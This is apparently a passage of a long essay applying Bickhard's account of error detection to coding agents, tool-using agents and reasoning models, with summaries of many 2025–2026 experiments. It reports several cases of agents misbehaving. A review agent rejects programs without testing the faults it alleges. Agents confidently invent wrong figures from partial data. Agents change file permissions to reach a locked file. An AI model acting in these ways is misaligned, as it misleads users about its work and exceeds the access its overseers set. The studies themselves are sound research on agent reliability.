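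Tao and colleagues gave the same repairing agent tests of varying quality. On 500 bugs, an agent built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 61.2% with no tests. Tests written by the same Qwen model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3% and selected official tests raised it to 69.4%. Only 22% of the Qwen model's tests both failed on the buggy code and passed on the known correct repair, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. Bad tests led the agent to revise code towards the wrong behaviour. Official tests also helped the stronger model, raising GPT-5.6's own success rate from 81.5% to 89.7%.

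In an earlier benchmark, *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 57.9% of faulty programs when they saw test results and 63.6% when they saw a mixture of feedback types. Test results are therefore useful, but they leave out information that other feedback supplies.

These gains are evidence that agents use information from failing tests. An agent that only reacted to reported failures, without making predictions of its own, could gain just as much, so the gains cannot show that agents anticipate anything.

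### Which system does the detecting

So far "the agent" has meant a model, its context, the scaffold and the test runner together. Bickhard's conditions apply to a single system, so whether the agent meets them depends on which of these belong to that system.

The model by itself is a poor candidate because its parameters do not change during the run. At step 6 of the February example, the only lasting record of the prediction is in the context. If an engineer replaced the model between steps 5 and 6, the new model would receive the same prediction and the same report. The model together with its context therefore makes the prediction and later finds it false.

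There is a case for including the test runner in the system too. It performs the comparison that catches the wrong answer for 2023, and without it the agent might never notice the error. Bickhard's robot also has separate parts for acting, sensing and storing the result, and his account doesn't require one part to do everything. Some scaffolds act on the test result without passing it to the model. In Tao and colleagues' system, the scaffold ends the run and submits the patch once it passes, so the larger system responds to the pass but the model does not.

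One objection to counting the test runner as part of the system is that it would do the same for code a person wrote, and its expected values come from the user. If consulting a standard were enough to make it part of the system, an answer key would be part of the pupil who looks up the answers, and we could no longer distinguish pupils who find their own mistakes from pupils who are told about them. Including the runner also removes most of what could prove the agent wrong. For Bickhard, a system's outputs must affect its later inputs "via the environment", which may or may not respond as anticipated. If the runner and the code are inside the system, a test run mostly passes information from one part of the system to another.

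An agent that can run code may not run the code it is supposed to check. Farrag had a coding agent review 300 short programs and let it run code during the reviews. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it first replaced the program under review with its own corrected version and ran only that. It rejected the original program in all 171, and in 170 of them it had not tested the fault it alleged. Across all 300 reviews, it rejected 18% of the correct programs.

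The model with its context is the best candidate for the system that detects the false prediction. The test runner is then part of the environment, as the door is for the robot, and the test report is the later internal state that the agent anticipates. The system that detects the wrong number of days has to include the runner, but it detects a departure from the user's standard. Including the runner adds a comparison like the thermostat's but no new anticipation.

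### Whether the model only continues a familiar text

A sceptic can object that even the model and its context together detect nothing. Models learn from many examples of programmers reporting a failed test and then posting a fix, so a model will produce something that looks like a fix after the word "failed" without comparing what it expected with what happened.

How the model acquired the pattern does not settle the question, because people also learn to debug by watching others do it. Continuing such a text well can also take more than the sceptic allows, since getting from "expected 28, got 29" to the right correction requires the model to connect the reported numbers with the condition in its code. A vague imitation of a fix would leave the tests failing. But the objection does apply to the anticipation, because a model can read a failure report and work out a correction without having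 expected the tests to pass.

False test results could help to separate these possibilities. An experimenter could leave a correct function unchanged but report that it returned 29 for 2023. A model that only follows the pattern will edit the working code. A model that compares the report with the code might notice that the code cannot produce that result, and rerun the test or call the function directly. The experimenter could also report "2 passed" for the reversed first draft. A model that trusts a false report may still have compared it with the code, since people often trust an instrument over their own reading. Better evidence of comparison would be that the model questions reports more often as they become less plausible.

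To test for an anticipation, the experimenter would also record the model's prediction before each run, then give the same report after a predicted pass and after a predicted failure, with the code held constant. If the model responded identically in both cases, the prediction did not affect its response.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested how six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, respond to a failed action followed by a failure message, a false success message or a neutral acknowledgement. After the failure message, every model was more likely to write the failed action again than it had been before the attempt. Most of the increase came from the models' tendency to copy text already in the context, and it made little difference whether the message reported failure or success. In the program-repair tasks, real error messages made the models slightly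 less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the copying effect was typically about 61 times as large. The larger models copied less. Gumaan warns against extrapolating this trend to much larger models, so the result may not hold for the models in current coding agents.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a placebo instead of a false result. Three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters retried problems that they had failed eight times, giving 290 combinations of model and problem. The models solved 26 when they saw their failed code with facts from the test run, 11 when they saw the code with a placebo of generic advice in the same format, and 8 when they saw the code alone. This suggests that the content of the feedback mattered, not just the signal to try again. But the models also solved 26 when they started afresh, and the placebo did better than the real facts in a small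 separate sample. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found no reliable difference between real feedback and placebos in small models.

Researchers have tested larger models with false results mostly outside coding. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's loop and prompt the same and changed only what its tools returned. An agent using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems with an accurate calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when its results were misleading. GPT-4o, answering questions from retrieved documents, scored 65.8 with accurate documents, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. These agents plainly used the content of the feedback. They followed misleading feedback even on problems they could have solved without it, which suggests that they seldom checked it against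 what they could work out themselves. The Qwen agent recovered most of its score when accurate documents followed the misleading ones.

In 11 runs in *Hearsay* (2026), the scaffold reported to the model that a failed test had passed, but the experiment measured whether an auditor could find the falsehood, not how the model reacted. No published study seems to have recorded what a current coding agent predicted and then given it false test results. This experiment would need little equipment, because the scaffold already writes the test report into the context and could change a line of it. Until someone runs it, there is good evidence that coding agents use test results, but much weaker evidence that a failed test contradicts anything they expected.

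## Agents whose actions fail

An agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error, even though nobody wrote a test to check that the file exists. An action can also fail without a test when a connection is refused, a page stays the same after a click, or an object slips from a robot's grip. These cases are closer to Bickhard's robot at the door than unit tests are. A test compares the output with a value that somebody supplied, such as 28 days, whereas the file's absence depends only on the disk. If the agent anticipated the file's text, the state of the disk has proved it wrong.

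An agent that detects such a failure still has to choose what to do next. In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bickhard gives the example of a frog whose tongue misses a fly. Sometimes it is best for the frog to try again, and sometimes to do something else. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that software agents have the same choice. A briefly overloaded server may respond to a second request, but an edit command with an empty field needs a different input, and an agent without permission should stop and tell the user. They class a missing file as ambiguous, because the right response could be to try another path, use another command or report the problem.

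### Whose standard a failed action misses

Such feedback is arguably independent of the designer's standard, because nobody decided the result. A programmer wrote the error message "No such file or directory" but did not decide that this file would be missing, and the user may have been sure it was there. The result can surprise both the user and the designer, so the agent is not simply consulting either of them.

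The argument against agents having norms of their own is that an event is a failure only relative to a goal, and the goal came from the prompt. Suppose an agent runs a command to print draft.txt and gets "No such file or directory".

| Instruction | What the agent anticipates | Is the anticipation true? | Has the task gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise draft.txt | The file's text | No | Yes |
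| Delete draft.txt and confirm that it is gone | The error message | Yes | No: the message confirms the deletion |
| Find out whether draft.txt exists | The file's text, because an old note mentions it | No | No: the agent has its answer |

Under the second instruction, the agent would have failed if the command had run without an error and printed the text. Under the third, the agent was wrong about the file but did the task correctly. A false anticipation is therefore not the same as a failed task. Once the agent anticipates something, only the contents of the disk determine whether it is right, but whether the result is a failure depends on the instruction.

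An unchanged screen likewise counts against a click only if the click should have changed it. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) warns its agent that a correct click may leave the screen unchanged, for example when it selects a colour before drawing. *OSExpert* (2026) gives the example of a click that should open a sidebar that is already open. The scaffold in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) marks a click as successful if it landed at the stated position, and leaves the model to judge whether the click had the intended effect.

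An agent chooses most of its steps itself, but it chooses them to complete the user's task. A user who asks for a bug fix may never mention the settings file that the agent decides to open. If the file is missing, the agent's own plan fails, but the agent needed the file only to fix the bug. A builder likewise draws up the list of materials, but what belongs on it depends on the house the client ordered. Whether an agent's goals could be its own in a stronger sense depends on where they come from, which is a question about its training.

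An action can also fail because it violates a standard that somebody set. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents tasks that required a file they had no permission to read. When the researchers let agents change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions would be a repair if somebody had set them by mistake, but a breach if an administrator had locked the file on purpose. The agent would see the same error message in both cases.

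### Rewards grounded in the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn from the effects of their actions instead of from human judgements of those actions. In much current training, a person rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it prevents the agent from discovering better strategies that the rater cannot recognize. They propose grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, and a tutor's on exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards when they report a consequence they experienced, such as how a cake tasted, instead of rating the recipe.

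The environment supplies measurements, but it does not determine which should count as reward. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, hunger, pain, power and energy consumption. An electricity meter does not determine whether a high reading is good, and a household and a power company might disagree.

Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. The user sets the goal, the developers build the network, and the network selects the signals, subject to the user's correction. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal. Grounded rewards therefore still depend on human judgement, but it applies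 to the choice of signals rather than to individual actions. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply, strongly disputes their view that they know, at least in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands.

Silver and Sutton also suggest giving the agent a world model, which brings their proposal closer to Bickhard's account. The model predicts the effects of the agent's actions, such as how a gym recommendation would change the user's heart rate, and learning corrects it when its predictions fail. The designers decide that the agent should predict heart rates, but the user's body determines which predictions are right. As with the missing file, the environment can show that an anticipation was false without making any outcome worth achieving.

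### How often agents notice

An error message partly reflects a programmer's judgment about which events the software should report as errors. A silent failure, in which the action goes wrong but the reply looks normal, is a purer case because there is no error message. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a commercial service for people by seniority and company size. A correct query for "vp" at companies in one size range returned 28,417 records. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned none. Replacing the comma in the size range with a hyphen returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size range. Every reply had the status code for success. An agent could detect these mistakes only if it had some idea of what to expect or ran another query to check.

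In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice explicit errors from tools and how often they notice results in the right format with the wrong content. Six models attempted 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading, for 1,920 trials in all. In most trials, the test software caused one of these failures in one tool call. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

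| Result of the tool call | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Successful call, no fault | 26.8% |

Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters require different responses, but agents noticed all three at almost the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error channel than to the content of a result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also supports this conclusion, since agents reported lower confidence when software attached a warning to a suspect result.

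Still, the agents questioned wrong values about twice as often as correct ones, so they detected some errors that nobody had labelled. One clue was a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. An agent can notice this by seeing that two pieces of information conflict, without anticipating a particular reading. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe this kind of check. The true detection rate may be higher, because an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as missing it.

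### How often agents recover

In Kraishan's trials, agents that noticed a failure recovered only somewhat more often than agents that missed the same kind of fault, and the link weakened once the analysis accounted for differences between models. Wrong values did little damage to the final state of the simulated services, mainly because the agents passed them on to the user instead of acting on them.

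Silent faults did far more damage in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where agents needed the results for later steps. The researchers tested nine models on ToolMaze, their benchmark of 400 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed. The faults here were temporary, so calling the tool again would have produced the right result.

| Model | No fault | Error message | Silent fault | Silent fault, with a warning in the prompt |
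|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 8.0 | 14.8 |

The warning covered how tools might fail and how to recover. The improvement suggests that the models could catch more silent faults but did not look for them unprompted. But in Kraishan's study, a general instruction to check each result had no effect on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues gave more specific advice.

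Newer models may do better, but general progress might not improve recovery much. Across the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery.

To study what agents do when they don't recover, Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on a real file system, databases and a local web server, and caused faults in 2,100 runs. The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of these runs, admitted failure or gave no answer in 37.1%, and confidently gave a wrong answer in 17.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, the share of confident wrong answers rose to 38.3%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. When agents were refused permission, 15.3% of runs ended in a confident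 wrong answer and 78.1% in an honest failure.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply made the difference by keeping the failing call the same and changing only what it returned. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. Telling agents never to invent data did not help with partial data, presumably because they did not know that any was missing.

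Written reasoning seems to help agents catch such faults. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. However, Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The two results may be compatible, because Kraishan's measure would miss a problem that a model noticed in its reasoning but left out of its message.

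Agents often respond wrongly even to explicit errors. After a temporary error, five of the six open models that Woo and colleagues tested retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Restating the error in a new user message and adding a sentence of advice raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 10 to 14 points. An agent's response to a failure therefore depends partly on how the scaffold presents the failure.

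### An agent that writes down what it expects

In most of these experiments, the agents did not have to state what they expected. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriGUI, a phone-operating agent that writes down the expected effect of each action, such as a new page opening. At the next step it compares the new screen with that expectation, and if they do not match, it diagnoses the problem and tries something else. This is very nearly Bickhard's design, except that VeriGUI uses a sentence instead of a pointer to a memory location.

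The researchers tested VeriGUI and other models on failed actions that had left the screen unchanged.

| Model | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on which VeriGUI-7B is built | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.1 rarely repeated a failed action, but it usually chose another wrong one. In a smaller version of VeriGUI, adding a reward for accurately predicting an action's effect raised correct recoveries from 48.1% to 51.1%. This is modest evidence that the predictions themselves help.

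The designers had to train this comparison into the model. To simulate failed actions, they showed it an old screen with a record that it had already acted, and they penalized a false claim of success more heavily than a false alarm. All the failures in training were unchanged screens, so VeriGUI may have learned to detect when nothing has changed rather than when its expectation was wrong. Testing it on a correct click on a colour, which also leaves the screen unchanged, would help distinguish these possibilities.

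### Which of the four conditions these agents meet

| Condition | Ordinary agent, error message | Ordinary agent, silent failure | VeriGUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates an outcome | Unclear: it can react to the error without one | Sometimes, though general knowledge may do the work | Yes, in writing |
| Has access to the actual outcome | Yes | Partly: the reply may look the same either way | Yes, if the effect shows on the screen |
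| Compares the two itself | Unclear | Sometimes: it questions wrong values about twice as often as right ones | Yes, though perhaps only for unchanged screens |
| Acts differently on a mismatch | Usually, but often in the wrong way | Seldom, unless the prompt warns of faults | Usually, and correctly about half the time |

Bickhard requires only occasional, fallible detection, so an agent with a low detection rate can still qualify. VeriGUI meets all four conditions, at least for actions that change nothing, and ordinary agents probably meet them some of the time. But ordinary agents detect errors most reliably when a programmer has already labelled the event as an error, and much less reliably when only their own expectations could reveal it. VeriGUI does better because its designers trained it to check, but they do not do the detecting, just as the engineer who installs the robot's pointers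 does not detect that the door is stuck. The designers did decide what VeriGUI should treat as a failure, however, and its user decides what it is trying to do.

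## Reasoning models that have learned to check themselves

VeriGUI compares its expectation with a new screen, and a coding agent gets a test report, but a reasoning model working through a mathematics problem gets no outside feedback. It may still write "wait, let me check that", redo a step and change its answer. This is self-verification, in which a model checks its own reasoning or answer without an outside verifier. It is harder to describe as consulting somebody else's standard, because nobody supplies one at that moment. But the model learned to reason through training in which a verifier marked its answers, so we need to know what that verifier did.

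### How a reward changes the model

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called group relative policy optimization.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).
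4. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model is asked eight times how many days February 2100 has, and answers correctly twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

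| Correct answers out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

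In the usual form of this training, every word of an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains "wait, let me check", the phrase becomes more likely whether or not the check helped. Over many problems, useful checks should be reinforced more than useless ones, because they turn some wrong answers into right ones. But phrases that often appear in correct answers without helping to produce them can also become more likely.

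During training, the verifier's score goes to the training program, which uses it to adjust the model's weights, and never enters the model's context. When a coding agent runs a unit test, by contrast, the report is added to the context and the weights don't change. After training, the verifier is gone and the weights are fixed, so a model rechecking its answer has only those weights, the question and the text it has already written.

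### What does the checking

The clearest evidence of a checking mechanism comes from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which used the R1-Zero recipe to train a small, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single game, CountDown. The model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it lists attempts such as 40 − 14 + 20 = 46, marks each failure "not 28", and writes "this works" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20.

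Attention heads are parts of a model that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Lee and colleagues found 33 heads, out of 576, that attended to the target number when the model reached a correct solution. They then switched these heads off in 300 cases where the model had found and accepted a correct solution. With the heads off, the model almost always failed to accept the solution and kept searching. Switching off just three of them had nearly the same effect. The model's verdict therefore depended on access to the target, not simply on a plausible amount of text having gone by.

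The target comes from the user's prompt, so like the ordinary thermostat's setting, it is a standard and not an anticipation. Rechecking a settled answer could come closer to what Bickhard requires. Suppose a model writes that February 2100 has 29 days, then recalculates using the exception for century years and gets 28. If the first answer led it to expect 29 again, the second result contradicted an expectation. But the model may just have calculated twice and kept the later result.

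Most problems do not state the result that the answer must match. Lee and colleagues suspect that models use similar mechanisms when they check answers against general knowledge instead, but the researchers did not find those mechanisms. In a larger DeepSeek model playing the same game, switching off the corresponding heads usually only delayed the correct verdict. The model first rejected a correct solution, then wrote "wait" and accepted it, so other parts of the network were probably checking too.

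For problems without a target in the prompt, there is evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the written reasoning of six models into stretches that each ended in an answer. Another AI model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict each label from the reasoning model's internal activity at the end of the stretch.

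On competition problems, the probe for a 32-billion-parameter model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probes' estimates were also mostly well calibrated, so answers rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right well before the model wrote it. A probe for a similar model without reasoning training did much worse.

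The signal may be less general than "knowing when they're right" suggests. A probe trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics scored only 56% on logic puzzles, close to guessing. The model also made poor use of the signal, as it kept rechecking answers that its own activity already indicated were probably correct. When the researchers stopped it as soon as the probe was confident, it wrote about 24% less text and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

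A probe can show that information about an error is present in a model, but this doesn't show that the model has detected the error, just as a doctor can detect a fever that the patient hasn't noticed. The model detects the error only if some part of it uses that information.

### Errors that models catch in other people's work

Some models can recognize an error but do not correct it when it is their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence is in its own answer, it may end the answer without correcting it.

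Tsui calculates the blind spot by dividing a model's accuracy after its "own" errors by its accuracy after the user's, then subtracting the result from 1. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors attributed to themselves. One Qwen model can run with or without extended reasoning. It reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without reasoning, 84.3% with reasoning, and 86.8% with "Wait" added instead.

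These models evidently had the ability to correct the planted errors but lacked a trigger for it. Tsui attributes this to the examples used in training. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example in two sets of reasoning text contains between 30 and 170. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics.

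The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, many of them trivial. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to recognize the rest. Every answer in the main test contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

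Mathematical proofs are harder to check because they often have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to declare it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Training on final answers had not taught the model to judge proofs, so they rewarded accurate judgments directly.

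Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a second model, the verifier, to reproduce these scores. The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist, so a third model checked whether the flaws were real.

The proof-writing model then had to write a proof and assess it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. The assessment earned full marks only if the score it gave the proof matched the verifier's and the flaws it listed were real. Assuming all listed flaws are real, the rewards are as follows.

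| The proof | The model's own score for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore earns more reward than denying it, and repairing the proof before submitting it earns the most. After this training, the model's proofs improved when it repeatedly assessed and revised them. When it used its own scores to pick the best of 32 attempts, the chosen proofs were well above the average attempt. The verifier that had trained the model also graded this test, so some agreement between its grades and the model's scores was expected. Mathematicians graded the competition results, however, and gave the model 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. For problems it had not fully solved,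 the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

This model detects many of its own errors without a mathematician present. But its grading scale, including the difference between a minor gap and a fatal one, came from the scoring guide that DeepSeek wrote and the mathematicians applied.

### Whether the reward creates the checking

DeepSeek's researchers described an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero stopped, wrote "wait" and re-evaluated its solution. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether the reward training had created this habit by giving 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was made. Even without that training, the base model wrote phrases such as "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

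*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that the behaviour emerged when researchers applied reward training directly to a small base model that reasons about images. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the base model already checked itself occasionally. The training method can reward only what the model writes in step 1, so the first checks must come from pretraining on human text or from chance. Lee and colleagues found that the heads used for checking in CountDown already had a similar function before the reward training. The three most important heads were less reliable then, which suggests that the reward improved an existing mechanism.

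*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a more surprising experiment, in which researchers replaced the verifier's marks with random ones. In the worked example, this would make a wrong answer as likely to get +1.73 as a right one. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, still gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

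Critics suspected that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that, given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, which can make the model more confident in reasoning it already tends to produce.

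Memorization cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similar ones on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies saved at many points in its training. Early copies gained almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Soon afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more carefully selected text, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain, and random rewards lowered the score of some copies saved later in training.

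Mao and colleagues also replaced the arithmetic questions with meaningless text during random-reward training. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Nothing in this training could have taught the model which answers were right, so the training must have made existing abilities easier to use. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

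These experiments measured accuracy, not self-verification, so they bear on checking only indirectly. They do show that a better score after training doesn't prove that the verifier taught the model anything about correctness. But for OLMo at the end of pretraining, correct marks raised accuracy far more than random ones did, and DeepSeek's proof model became a good judge of its own work only after training that rewarded judging. The reward seems mostly to strengthen the weak or unreliable checking that pretraining left, and enough training can produce an ability that the model did not usefully have before. This doesn't settle whether being selected in this way gives the checking a function.

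### Checks that change the answer

A model can write "let me double-check" without checking anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that steps expressing checking or reconsideration often made up a third or more of a reasoning model's text, and were not reliably more common on harder problems.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often a reasoning model's reflections changed its answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models and marked each point where a model reached an answer. Over 90% of the reflections that followed left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

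A check can be genuine even if it only confirms an answer. Most first answers on the easier tests were right, and a good check should leave those unchanged. To judge the checks, we would need to know what share of wrong first answers the models corrected. The count also leaves out errors that a model fixed before it reached its first answer. Still, a gain of a few points means that some checks catch real errors, and Bickhard requires only occasional detection of errors.

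In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions containing either one or six successive answers. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 points from better correction afterwards. Training on text with a lot of checking can therefore make a model more accurate without making it much better at checking.

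d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a solution. They trained Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters with verifiable rewards and examined over a million solutions from different stages of training. Only about 6.3% contained such a change, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the others. The changes did not become more common with training. This does not prove that changing strategy is harmful, since a model is more likely to change course on a problem it finds hard. But when the researchers prompted the models to reconsider answers about which they were very uncertain, accuracy on the standard set of 500 problems rose by 8.41 points. The models could benefit from a second look, but seldom took one at the right time.

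One way to test whether a written step affects the answer at all is to alter it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the two changes to get the step's score. For example, if changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 with them altered, the step's score is (0.02 + 0.20)/2, or 0.11.

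The second measurement is the fairer test of a check, because a check should matter most when an earlier step is wrong. Many steps scored very low on both measurements. Roughly 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, wrote on a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, but the model still gave the wrong answer. In another, the model used the check and recovered the right answer.

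The researchers could also make a model follow a check it had ignored and correct the earlier error by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity while it processed the step. The two examples therefore differ in what the model does with a check, even though the text may look equally careful in both.

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of reasoning, that checking raises accuracy if the checker's error rates are low enough, and that the checker does not have to be strong. Suppose a model's attempts are right 60% of the time, and its check passes 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the model keeps making fresh attempts until one passes, its final answer will be right about 68% of the time (0.42/(0.42 + 0.20)). A check that passed right and wrong answers equally often would leave accuracy at 60%, however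 long the check was.

### When the self-assessment and the revision disagree

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that a reasoning model might state that an answer is doubtful without giving it up. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly concludes from a program's source code that the program has a security flaw. A usually reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one tend to be defective, but points to no particular error. The part of the agent that judges its own conclusions accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion.

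Agolli thinks a designer might make an agent worse by responding to this apparent malfunction with a rule that the agent must drop any conclusion it judges unjustified. To explain why, Agolli distinguishes three things. A system may contain information about its errors, which a probe could read. It may use that information when it decides whether to keep a conclusion. And the information may be available to its self-assessment. People tend to assume that a reasoner's self-assessment can draw on any information the reasoner uses.

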